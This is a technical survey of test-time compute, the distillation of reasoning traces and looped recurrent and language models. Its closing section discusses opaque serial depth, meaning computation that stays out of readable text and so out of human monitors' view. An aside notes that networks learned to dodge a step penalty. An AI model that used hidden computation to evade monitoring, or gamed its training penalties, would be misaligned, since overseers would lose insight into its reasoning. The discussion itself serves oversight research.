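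The time needed to check attempts also limits sampling. A program that checks one attempt per second would get through a million in under twelve days, and the work divides easily among many machines. A person spending a minute on each would need almost two years without a break. The six orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson found for sampling therefore depend on quick checking, and also on failed attempts doing no harm. They expect few economically important tasks to meet both conditions, and name hacking and chip design as possible ones.

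Even there, the six orders of magnitude may be an overestimate. AlphaCode's pass@*k* was still rising at the end of the measured range, but Villalobos and Atkinson think it might level off with enough attempts. Pass@*k* did level off in Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, even though it counts a problem as solved if any of the *k* attempts is correct.

Later work has looked at other ways to use the same tokens when no reliable checker exists. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a 32-billion-weight reasoning model different token budgets on MATH problems. One longer chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than a majority vote among several shorter ones, but the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster because its attempts could run at the same time.

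The Train-to-Test results depend on recognition more than any of these. Roberts and colleagues calculated pass@*k* from the probability that each model gave to the known correct answer, so no system in their experiments had to choose among its attempts. Because a model is scored only on the probability it gives to the text of the answer, it can score 0.14 percent on ARC-Easy, where guessing among the four options would get 25 percent. On a task with a proof checker or good tests, a user would get close to the calculated result. On a task where the system has to choose by vote, a small overtrained model with rare successes could lose most of its advantage, and a larger model that is right more often on its first attempt may be the better one to train.

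## Training fast models on the output of slow reasoning

Once a checker has picked out a correct attempt, a developer can also train a model on the attempt's text. This is a form of distillation, and developers have three uses for it. They may want a smaller model that still reasons at length but uses less compute per token. They may want the same model to reason more briefly, which takes fewer tokens. Or they may want a model that answers at once, with all of the reasoning moved into its weights.

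### How reasoning becomes training data

A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company DeepSeek describes using its reasoning model R1 as a teacher to produce about 800,000 training examples for other models, the students.

1. Collect questions, most of them with answers that a program or another model can check.
2. Have a version of R1 from partway through its training write several responses to each question.
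3. Keep only the responses with a correct final answer. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and for the rest another DeepSeek model compares the answer with a reference solution.
4. Drop traces that mix languages or that contain long paragraphs or blocks of code, since these are hard to read.
5. Train the student to predict every next token of the trace and the answer, just as in pre-training.

About 627,000 of the examples cover mathematics, code, science and logic, and the rest are general requests such as writing and translation. The examples average about 5,400 tokens each, for a total of 4.3 billion. Training a student with 32 billion weights on one pass through the set takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual formula, or 0.3 percent of the estimate for GPT-3's training. That figure leaves out the compute the teacher used to write the traces, including the ones DeepSeek threw away.

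Checking the traces for correct answers seems to matter much less than choosing the right questions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a model on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. Their grader judged only 53.6 percent of the traces correct, but the training still worked well. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tried many ways of filtering out wrong answers and found that none gave a significant improvement. This is likely because the answer takes up only a handful of the thousands of tokens in a trace, so nearly everything the student imitates is reasoning. By contrast, when Muennighoff and colleagues picked their 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, scores on a mathematics competition fell by around 30 percent.

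### Smaller models that still reason at length

DeepSeek trained six open models on its 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table compares four of them with R1, which has 671 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token. AIME 2024 is a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students, and MATH-500 is a set of mostly easier competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
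| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The students fell further behind the teacher on harder tests. The student with 7 billion weights scored 4.5 points lower than the teacher on MATH-500 and 24 points lower on AIME. The gap on GPQA was almost as large as on AIME, probably because GPQA requires scientific knowledge, and a small network has less room to store it. Only about 10,000 of the training examples were about science.

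More run-time compute recovered much of the lost accuracy in mathematics. A majority vote among 64 attempts raised the 7-billion-weight student's AIME score from 55.5 to 83.3 percent, the same score the 32-billion-weight student reached with 64 attempts. R1 reached 86.7 percent with majority voting, one more problem out of 30.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0 percent on AIME, against 72.6 for the distilled model of the same size. Early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion weights had failed because the models started repeating themselves as their answers grew longer, though a mathematics model with 7 billion weights scored 22.3 percent, against 7.9 for its ordinary version. So a small network can carry out long reasoning that it could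 hardly have discovered by trial and error. This fits the worry that training in small steps may not produce a network that searches, even when the network is large enough to run the search.

Surprisingly few examples can be enough. The next table compares models with 32 billion weights. Muennighoff and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary Alibaba model, for 26 minutes on 16 graphics chips. Bespoke-32B is an open model that learned from R1's traces.

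| Model | Training traces | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 93.0% | 58.1% |
| R1's student | 800,000 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |

Trained on 1,000 traces, s1 gained about half as much on AIME as R1's student gained from 800,000, and more than 80 percent as much on MATH-500. The teachers differed, so the comparison is rough. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pre-trained weights. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, but they may be enough to teach a model to write out its steps and check them. The harder AIME problems still needed far more data.

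Guha and colleagues instead looked for the best large dataset. They ran more than 1,000 experiments. In most of them, they changed one step of the recipe, produced 31,600 examples and trained the same 7-billion-weight model on them. Taking up to 16 answers from the teacher for each question improved the results. The best teacher was QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, even though it scored lower than R1 on the tests.

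The final model, OpenThinker3-7B, learned from 1.2 million examples and scored 69.0 percent on AIME 2024. Earlier versions trained on about 17,000, 114,000 and a million examples scored 14.3, 29.3 and 60.7 percent, respectively. The recipe also changed between versions, so the gain doesn't come from more data alone.

Guha and colleagues also held back some tests until they had chosen the recipe. On one of them, AIME 2025, OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.3 percent, about 16 points lower than on the 2024 exam, which had guided their choices. R1's student of the same size, which they did not train, dropped 13 points, from 51.3 to 38.0, so most of OpenThinker3-7B's drop has some cause other than their use of the 2024 exam. The 2025 exam may be harder, or the 2024 problems may have been more familiar.

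OpenThinker3-7B's lead over R1's student depends partly on how it is measured. Its developers report 53.7 percent on GPQA against 33.2 for R1's student, but DeepSeek reported 49.1 for the same student, which would cut the lead to under 5 points. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, was the only one of the twelve tests on which OpenThinker3-7B trailed, with 10.2 percent against 12.4.

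### Shorter reasoning from the same model

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers tends to make reasoning longer. R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone, went from hundreds to thousands of tokens per answer during training. A developer who wants the same skill with fewer tokens can limit length during training, change the training examples, or cut the reasoning short at run time.

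The simplest limit is a token budget. DeepSeek capped R1-Zero's responses at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 training steps, then doubled the cap. Response length and scores both jumped at that point. A response that hits the cap has no final answer to reward, so the cap had probably kept the model from learning from its longest solutions, which are likely to be for the hardest problems.

A length penalty works differently, by subtracting a little reward for each token. Its effect depends on how the training turns rewards into changes to the weights. R1's method has the model answer each question 16 times and scores every attempt *i* against the group:

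$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here *r* is the reward, and training makes attempts with a positive *A* more likely. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and every thousand tokens bring a penalty of 0.01. DeepSeek's own rewards had no such penalty. On an easy question all 16 attempts may be correct, and without the penalty they would all have the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from them. With the penalty, an attempt of 2,000 tokens earns 0.98 and one of 10,000 earns 0.90. Dividing by the standard deviation makes that small gap as large as a gap between right and wrong, so even a tiny penalty strongly favours shorter attempts.

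When all 16 attempts at a problem fail, a length penalty gives the shortest failure the highest score. The model then learns to give up sooner on the problems it finds hardest, where a longer search might eventually have succeeded. When some attempts succeed, the reward for a correct answer outweighs the penalty. Penalizing only correct attempts for their length removes the pressure to give up early, because 16 failures then all score 0.

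A developer can also teach a model to reason briefly by training it on short traces. For simple sums such as 5 + 4, DeepSeek included traces of only a few sentences, and for a greeting it included no reasoning. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite existing traces according to the problem's difficulty. A simple problem gets an analysis, an approach and a summary. A moderate one also gets a first attempt, a reflection on it and an improvement, and a highly complex one gets a breakdown into subproblems with a reflection on each. The rewriting removes dead ends and keeps reflection only for problems that seem to need it. A student trained on such traces would see much less of the teacher's trial and error.

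The length of a model's reasoning can be controlled at run time without further training. Muennighoff and colleagues cut s1's reasoning off at a chosen length and made it answer. To lengthen the reasoning, they blocked the marker that ends it and added the word "Wait". In one case, s1 had counted two *r*'s in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it reread the question and found three. Extending the reasoning raised s1's AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, or from 15 to 17 of 30 problems. The gain levelled off after about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often made the model repeat itself.

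Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives some evidence that commercial models have become briefer. Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much less verbose than Claude Sonnet 3.7's. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve roughly 27 percent, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of shorter reasoning, because GPT-5.2 is a different model and costs more per token.

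### Answering without written steps

Two studies from 2024 tried to remove the written reasoning altogether. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a slow method on questions without known answers, sampling the model several times on each. They kept an answer if the samples agreed often enough, then trained the model to give it directly.

This worked for methods that rephrase a question before answering, remove irrelevant or slanted material from a prompt, or judge a text in several separate steps. The resulting models did better than the original model answering directly, and some beat the slow method. It failed for step-by-step mathematical reasoning, as The Decoder reports in *Distilling multi-step "System 2" reasoning into AI language models*. A model may be able to learn to rephrase a question or ignore a distraction in a single pass, whereas a calculation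 has intermediate results that the model has to keep somewhere.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, moved a calculation into a model's weights by gradually removing the written steps. They first trained the model to write out its working. They then deleted the working from the training examples one token at a time, starting from the beginning and training further after each deletion, until the model went straight from question to answer.

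The product 12 × 34 illustrates what such a student has to do. The teacher writes down 48 and 360, then adds them to get 408. Deng and colleagues have it write the last digit of every number first, so it can carry as it goes. By the time it reaches the answer, it only has to add digits that are already in the text. The student writes the same three digits with nothing to look back on except the question:

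1. For the last digit, it needs 2 × 4, and writes 8.
2. For the middle digit, it needs 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which add up to 10, and it writes 0.
3. For the first digit, it needs 1 × 3 plus the 1 carried from the middle, and writes 4.

The text doesn't show the carried 1, since a middle digit of 0 could come from a sum of 0 or 10. The student has to retrieve it from its internal state or compute it again. Multiplying two nine-digit numbers involves 81 one-digit products, and the ninth digit of the answer depends on nine of them plus everything carried from the right. The teacher spreads this work over 246 written tokens, while Deng and colleagues' student, GPT-2 Small, has 12 layers to compute each digit.

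The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models that wrote out their steps, students after the gradual removal, and models trained only on questions and answers.

| Task | Model | Written steps | Steps removed gradually | Trained on answers only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100 | 95 | 1 |
| 7 × 7 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| 9 × 9 digits | GPT-2 Small | 100 | 99 | 0 |
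| School word problems | GPT-2 Small | 41 | 30 | 13 |
| School word problems | Phi-3, 3.8 billion weights | 74 | 31 | 28 |
| School word problems | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 68 | 51 | 38 |

At nine digits the student was 11 times faster and lost one point of accuracy. The loss grew suddenly at 11 digits, where the student could not learn to do all the steps without writing them out. When Deng and colleagues stopped training with part of the working still written out, the student kept more than 70 percent accuracy and ran four times as fast as the version that wrote out all of it.

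Compression worked less well on the word problems, and Phi-3 kept almost none of the benefit of its written steps on them. The written solutions were only about 24 tokens long, so their length can't be the cause. A nine-digit multiplication takes the same steps every time, but each word problem needs its own sequence of steps, which the student has to choose as well as carry out.

The training also took a lot of compute and was unstable. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens of the intermediate steps in each pass through the data, and needed about 31 passes over 808,000 examples to remove all the steps for nine-digit numbers. Removing 16 tokens per pass made the training fail on seven-digit numbers. One of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random starting point never recovered after the steps were removed.

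In some more recent methods, the model takes extra steps before answering, but each step is a list of numbers inside the network instead of text. Coconut trains these steps only through the final answer, and CODI matches the student's whole line of reasoning to a teacher's. *SIM-CoT* (2025), a later method, supervises each hidden step separately, which was more stable in its experiments. These models still use run-time compute for several steps, so they fall between reasoning models and models that answer at once.

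*NaturalThoughts* (2025) compares students trained on a teacher's long reasoning with students trained on its short, direct answers. The short answers were 27 times shorter and lowered accuracy by 4.6 percent. A student trained on a random mixture could answer in either style or choose between them. The best result, 38.9 percent, came from training the student on long reasoning for difficult questions and short answers for easy ones, which was 1.3 percent better than using long reasoning for everything. The student fails most questions on this test, so the small loss from short answers shows little about the problems that long reasoning can solve.

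### Procedures and frequent answers

A student that matches its teacher may have learned the procedure or only the usual answers, as with the Hex network that copied a tree search. Deng and colleagues' nine-digit multiplier can't be relying on stored answers, because it was trained on only 808,000 of the roughly 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of nine-digit numbers. It must have learned some way of calculating. But they trained and tested each student on numbers of a single length, so this one's method might work only for nine-digit numbers.

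For language models that still write out their reasoning, the evidence is less direct. Epoch AI describes heavily distilled models as more brittle, meaning they fail more easily outside familiar conditions, and suspects that benchmark scores overstate their ability. It presents this as an impression and cites no experiment. The models distilled from R1 lose more on AIME, which is consistent with that impression, but any smaller model would be expected to lose more on harder problems.

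One possible cause of brittleness is that small models lack the capacity to learn rare cases. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues, who found a critical model size below which a network can't learn rare, complex tasks, however much data it gets, because the common tasks use up its capacity. A small student trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics traces might likewise learn the usual methods well and the unusual ones hardly at all, which would barely show in its average score.

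Another worry is that a student model chooses its answer first and then writes reasoning that played no part in the choice. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) tests for this in a model distilled to answer medical exam questions. The model writes out its full reasoning and picks an option. The test then cuts the reasoning off before the first step and after each step, and measures the probability of that option at each point. If the model had chosen in advance, the probability would start high and hardly move. The results ruled out this simple account. Self-corrections also became slightly more common after distillation, rising from 6.8 to 8.2 percent of steps. But the model's reasoning got worse while its accuracy improved, so a student's score can rise even when it has copied the reasoning procedure poorly.

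### Repeating the cycle

Developers can train a language model in a loop like AlphaZero's by distilling its slow output back into the same model and repeating the process. This is called iterated distillation and amplification. The amplification can come from longer reasoning or from many attempts filtered by a checker. By the pass@*k* formula, 16 attempts will almost always include a correct solution if the model succeeds 30 percent of the time, but will include one only 1.6 percent of the time if it succeeds once in a thousand attempts. The cycle therefore works fastest on problems the model can nearly solve already.

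DeepSeek has published details of about one and a half rounds of this cycle. It collected traces from R1-Zero, kept the correct ones, and had people and another model rewrite them. It trained R1 on a few thousand of these examples, then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek then sampled the improved model to produce most of the 800,000 examples, trained on them, and finished with more reinforcement learning.

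After each of these four stages in turn, R1 solved 23, 30, 33 and 34 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems, compared with 17 percent for R1-Zero. R1 solved nearly all the easy ones after every stage. The large training set in the third stage added about 3 points on hard problems and nothing on medium ones, so the model gained less from training on its own best output than from the reinforcement learning before it.

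DeepSeek also tried a closer copy of AlphaZero's loop but abandoned it. It split answers into steps, used tree search with a learned value estimate to find solutions, and trained both the model and the value estimate on the results. A language model can continue a text in vastly more ways than the few dozen legal moves in a chess position, so DeepSeek limited how many continuations the search could try at each point. The search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also had difficulty training a value estimate good enough to guide each step, so the model didn't keep improving from one round to the next. Tree search did help at run time with a value estimate trained beforehand, and DeepSeek says its failure doesn't prove the method unworkable.

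Outsiders can't tell how far other companies have taken the cycle. Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of it in public data and found only conditions that would favour it, such as smaller models and falling costs for generating text, which make it cheaper to produce training traces in bulk. Companies also want both to serve users, so neither is evidence that anyone runs the cycle repeatedly.

Yu and colleagues imagined that a system that keeps learning would do the tasks it had mastered directly and save slow reasoning for those it couldn't yet do well. But R1, unlike AlphaZero's network, learned to reproduce whole reasoning traces, so it still has to write out thousands of tokens for every new question.

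## Recurrent networks that solve harder problems by running longer

A reasoning model lengthens its computation by writing more tokens. A looped network can do so inside a single forward pass, by applying the same layers again. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, study a type they call a Deep Thinking network:

$$f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))$$

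Here *p* is a layer that turns the problem *x* into features, the internal numbers the network works on. The block *r* has four layers, and the network applies it *m* times, first to these features and then to the block's own output. Three final layers, *h*, turn the features into an answer. With *m* = 3 the network computes *h*(*r*(*r*(*r*(*p*(*x*))))).

Every pass uses the same weights, so a developer can train the network with *m* = 30 and later run it with *m* = 300. That takes about ten times the compute per problem and no further training. An ordinary network has different weights in each layer and isn't trained to repeat any of them.

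### From easy problems to harder ones

*Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) tested on three tasks whether raising *m* helps with problems harder than any in training. For prefix sums, the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and outputs at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd, so 1011 becomes 1101. For mazes, it reads a picture and marks the pixels on the route from start to finish. For chess puzzles, it marks the square a piece should leave and the square it should move to.

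The networks trained on 32-bit strings, 9×9 mazes and 600,000 easy chess puzzles. With the same number of passes as in training, the string networks solved only 25 to 35 percent of 40-bit strings, slightly more than ordinary networks of the same depth. With more passes, they solved over 90 percent. Maze networks trained with 20 passes solved about half of 13×13 mazes, and five extra passes raised that above 70 percent. The gains in chess were modest.

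Schwarzschild and colleagues gave one maze to a network trained with six passes and read its output after each pass. After four passes, the output showed two routes leading away from the start. Over the next passes, the network's confidence rose for pixels on the correct route and fell for the others. The output matched the solution exactly at the seventh pass, one more than in training. It was still correct at the eighth, but a few pixels flipped at the ninth.

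Narrowing two routes to one could be a comparison of routes, but filling in dead ends would produce the same pictures. The generator for these mazes starts with a wall around every square and opens passages as it visits new ones, which normally leaves a single route between any two points, so filling in dead ends would solve them. On prefix sums, the outputs settled from the first bit to the last, much as a person would count along the string, and that involves no search. In one chess puzzle, the network first gave some weight to several rook moves and a queen check, then settled on the rook, and finally on where to move it. That looks more like choosing among options, but the outputs show only how the network ranked the moves, not how it judged them. (Studies of internals offer better evidence, for example on recurrent agents that plan in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.)

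### When extra passes ruin a correct answer

The flipped pixels at the ninth pass are a mild case of overthinking, in which a looped network reaches a correct answer and then loses it by running longer. Schwarzschild's group partly avoided the problem by scoring each network on the pass where it was most confident. When Bansal and colleagues ran such networks for many more passes, the networks' accuracy on 13×13 mazes collapsed.

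They traced this to two weaknesses. The problem enters the network only once, through *p*, so small errors in the features can build up over many passes until information about the problem is lost. Training with a fixed *m* also requires a right answer only at the last pass, so the network can learn steps that work at pass 30 but do harm at pass 31.

For the first weakness, Bansal and colleagues feed the problem back in at every pass, which they call recall. The block then computes *r*([φ, *x*]), where φ is the current features. For the second, they train the network to improve on partly finished work:

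1. Pick a random number *n* from 0 to 29, run *n* passes, and treat the resulting features as a fixed starting point.
2. Pick a random number *k* from 1 to 30 − *n*, run *k* more passes, and measure the error of the answer.
3. Run the usual 30 passes from the beginning and measure that error too.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce a weighted average of the two errors.

The network can't rely on knowing which pass it is on, because it might start from any of them. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at each network's best number of passes. The chess puzzles are the 100,000 that come next in difficulty after those in the training set.

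| Network | 512-bit strings | 59×59 mazes | Harder chess puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network of the same training depth | 0 | 0 | 61.2 |
| Deep Thinking network | 0 | 0 | 78.8 |
| With random starting states only | 11.3 | 0 | 82.3 |
| With recall only | 96.2 | 82.7 | 82.1 |
| With both | 97.1 | 97.3 | 82.7 |

Recall accounted for most of the improvement on strings and mazes. Adding random starting states cut the passes needed for 512 bits from 466 to 237 and made the maze results much more consistent between training runs. In chess, only the network with both changes stayed accurate as it ran for more passes, while the others declined after about 70.

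Longer problems need more passes because each pass moves information only a short distance. With recall, a pass has five layers, and each layer combines only neighbouring positions, so information moves at most five positions per pass. The last output for a 512-bit string depends on the first bit, so the network needs at least about 100 passes to solve it, whatever its weights. It therefore had to learn a step that stays useful well past the 30 passes of training. Extra passes may have helped less in chess partly because a chessboard always has 64 squares, so they aren't needed to connect distant parts of the input.

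Bansal and colleagues also tested the network on 100 mazes of 201×201, using about 2,000 passes, and it solved 74. In 20 of the 26 failures, only one of the 166,464 pixels was wrong. An 801×801 maze took 20,000 passes. The averages exclude training runs that scored below 99 percent on the training problems, including one in five of the maze networks with recall. A developer can spot these failed runs from their training accuracy, without any hard test problems.

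To test whether the network was using the maze in front of it, Bansal and colleagues ran it for 50 passes on one maze, then started it on another maze from the resulting features. Networks without recall never solved the new maze. Networks with both changes solved it every time, in about 29 passes on average compared with 22 from a normal start.

### Why the starting point should not matter

*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of when extra passes help. It calls a looped network path independent if, for a given problem, the network ends up in the same state wherever it starts. For example, repeatedly replacing *x* with (*x* + 1)/2 leads to 1 from any starting number, and more steps make the result more accurate. Starting from 9, the sequence runs 5, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. Repeatedly replacing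 *x* with *x* + 1 is not path independent, because the result depends on the starting number and the number of steps. Running this rule longer changes the result without making it more accurate.

Anil and colleagues measured how much a network's final state depends on its starting state. They ran the network on a problem, ran it again on the same problem starting from the final state of a different one, and compared the two results. A score of 1 means the two final states point in the same direction. On 13×13 mazes, a network scoring 1.00 solved every maze, while one scoring 0.32 solved 87 percent. When they searched for starting states that would mislead the networks, the lower-scoring network's accuracy fell to 0 percent, while the other's stayed at 100.

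They also changed path independence directly, because these scores could reflect some other difference between good and bad networks. They retrained 12 prefix-sum networks, some with random starting features or a random number of passes, and others with a penalty for reaching similar final states from different starts. The first two changes raised the score and accuracy on longer strings, and the penalty lowered both. Bansal's random starting states probably work for the same reason.

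A path-independent network can end in a repeating cycle instead of a single state, and some networks that did still solved nearly every maze. Path independence also doesn't show whether the network searches on the way to that state or cycle.

### Charging for thinking time

Earlier work on recurrent networks gave them a way to stop, and training usually encouraged them to stop soon. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduced a method in which the network produces a halting value between 0 and 1 after each step. The network stops once these values add up to at least 0.99, then averages its outputs using the values as weights, with the last one adjusted so that the weights sum to 1. If the first three values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops at step three and the last weight becomes 0.2. Training adds a penalty of τ times the sum of the number of steps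 and the last weight, which is 3.2τ in this example. Without the penalty, the network tends to run for as long as it can.

Graves tested the method on parity, where the network sees 64 numbers at once and has to tell whether the count of 1s is odd. A network that took one step was wrong almost 40 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With a τ of 0.03 or less, average errors fell below 5 percent. Results depended heavily on τ, and Graves found no obvious way to choose it. An earlier version penalized the expected number of steps, but networks learned to avoid the penalty by placing nearly all their halting weight on the first step and making the numbers in a later step so large that it still dominated the average.

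Graves suspected that a higher penalty on running time makes the network change its method as well as take fewer steps, by working out the parity of larger chunks at each step. Hubinger and colleagues expect such a penalty to cause this kind of shift toward precomputed answers. But Graves measured only errors and step counts, so his suggestion is unconfirmed.

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the direct charge with a preference. At each step *n*, the network gives a probability λₙ of stopping now if it hasn't stopped already, so the chance of stopping at exactly step *n* is

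$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j=1}^{n-1}(1-\lambda_j)$$

Training minimises the average error, weighted by these probabilities, plus a penalty if they differ from a preset distribution that favours early stopping but allows any number of steps. When this distribution had an average of ten steps, the network settled at about three.

Banino and colleagues also trained networks on vectors of 96 elements with up to 48 non-zero entries and tested them on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and used about five steps, while Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance. Training that mildly favors speed can therefore still produce a network that solves harder problems, though here the vectors stayed the same length and the number of non-zero entries at most doubled.

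A stronger preference for finishing early may hurt performance on larger problems. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal's group encouraged this preference by weighting errors at later passes more heavily. The resulting networks solved 72 percent of 512-bit strings, compared with 97 percent without the heavier weighting. On mazes, they were over 99 percent accurate in training and solved 94 percent at 33×33, but none at 59×59. A developer testing only on slightly larger mazes would have missed most of the damage. This is some of the most direct evidence that time pressure in training affects what a network learns. Nobody examined the networks' internal workings, though, so they may have learned a faulty version of the same procedure rather than a different one.

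### Looped language models

Prefix sums and mazes have known solutions that repeat one simple step, but most text has no such solution. Results are less encouraging when language models run past their training depth.

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. It has two opening layers, a loop of four layers and two closing layers, so 32 loops make it 132 layers deep. The design resembles Bansal's. The model starts from random features and receives its input again at every loop. In training, it ran for a random number of loops, 32 on average. Geiping and colleagues hoped that a model with few weights and much computation would learn general methods instead of memorising answers.

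Geiping and colleagues report that extra loops improve reasoning scores, sometimes dramatically, up to a compute load equivalent to 50 billion weights. School mathematics problems gained more from extra loops than a test of common knowledge did. But 50 billion is roughly 32 loops through 1.5 billion weights, and 32 is the average number of loops in training. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that the model benefits from up to 50 loops, and by their formula for choosing loop counts, roughly one training batch in eight ran longer than that. So the model improves with more run-time compute, but these results come from within the range of loop counts it trained on.

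Ouro, a later family of looped models, was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens with four loops. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* that its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. Four loops through 2.6 billion weights use as much compute per token as one pass through about 10 billion, so the looped model saves memory but not computation.

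Ouro also has an exit gate, which estimates after each loop whether to stop. Training pushed the gate toward always using the last loop, so Zhu and colleagues added a loss term that keeps all four exits in use without favouring any of them. They then froze the rest of the model and trained only the gate to continue when another loop would noticeably improve the prediction, so the pressure for speed affected only when the model stops.

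In controlled experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that looping didn't let a model store more facts, since looped and ordinary models both held about two bits per weight. But looped models were much better at combining facts, for example when a question required using one fact to look up another. This supports the hope that extra computation helps with procedures more than with storage, although combining two facts is a far simpler procedure than search.

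Several studies from 2026 ran looped language models for more loops than in training. *Parcae* (2026) tested models at four sizes with up to twice their average training loops and found that improvement stops near the training average. It fits the loss with

$$L(T) = L_\infty + Z e^{-zT}$$

where *T* is the number of loops and the other terms are constants. Each extra loop removes a fixed fraction of the gap that remains, and *L*<sub>∞</sub>, which no number of loops can beat, depends on the training.

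Other models got slightly worse when run for more loops than they trained with, which is another case of overthinking. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026), a small model trained with two to four loops did best at three, with a loss of 2.909, and its loss was 0.038 higher at eight. *SanSi* (2026) trained looped models to make decisions. One trained with four loops fell from 70.8 percent accuracy to 69.6 when run for eight. One trained with eight fell from 72.0 percent to 70.1 at sixteen, as the extra loops changed 5.1 percent of its answers from right to wrong and only 3.3 percent from wrong to right. Ouro was one exception, as its harmful responses to a set of dangerous requests kept declining when it ran for more loops than in training.

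*Loop-Count Schedules* attributes its flat result partly to the measure, because predicting ordinary text may not reward extra computation as a reasoning test would. But that can't be the whole explanation, because *SanSi* also included liar chains and object swaps, tasks in which researchers can set the number of reasoning steps required. On lengths the model hadn't trained on, sixteen loops scored the same as eight, at about 73 percent on liar chains and 64 percent on object swaps. A reusable step should have helped on these problems, as it did on prefix sums. The model's final layers had learned to read only the first eight loops, which may partly explain why more loops didn't help.

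Repeating the layers of an ordinary language model doesn't work either. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that repeating the layers of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B model gave no improvement. Looping became useful when a little of the original input was mixed back in at each loop, as in Bansal's recall, and the model was trained further.

So far, looping is also an inefficient use of computation. *Closing the Loop* compares a looped model with an ordinary model that has 2.7 times as many weights and uses the same inference compute. The looped model never outscored the ordinary one, though it came within about a point on mathematics and reading comprehension. It trailed on knowledge and took more compute to train. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) therefore holds that every looped model should beat both the same model without the loop and the best other use of the extra compute. *LoopCoder-v2* points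 out that each loop also adds the delay of another run through the repeated layers and, in the usual implementation, its own stored data for every earlier token.

The maze networks can solve problems far outside their training just by running more passes, so run-time compute replaces additional training. The looped language models tested in 2026 gain almost nothing from running more loops than they were trained with, so developers must first use compute to train them with those loops.

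### Computation that never appears as text

Loops matter for oversight even when they bring only modest gains. A reasoning model writes its long chain of steps in words a person can read, while a looped model carries its intermediate results as lists of numbers. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this difference as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable text.

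Redwood Research turned this into a measure that a developer can calculate before training, from the design of the system. It counts text as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human writing and if training never adjusts it as a continuous quantity. For an ordinary transformer, the opaque depth of one forward pass is roughly

$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 \text{width} \rceil + \lceil \log_2 \text{length} \rceil + 17\right)$$

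where the width is the number of features per token, the length is the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The bracket counts the basic operations that must follow one another within a layer.

A model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning has the opaque depth of a single pass, because the count restarts at each readable token, whereas looping within a pass multiplies the depth. Geiping's model has 5,280 features per token and trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so each layer contributes 52 + 12 + 17 = 81. Its eight layers would give a depth of about 650 without looping, compared with 10,700 at 32 loops and 16,500 at 50. Redwood Research says that no open model reasoning in text exceeds 17,000, so at 50 loops Geiping's model, with only 3.5 billion weights, would come close to that limit.

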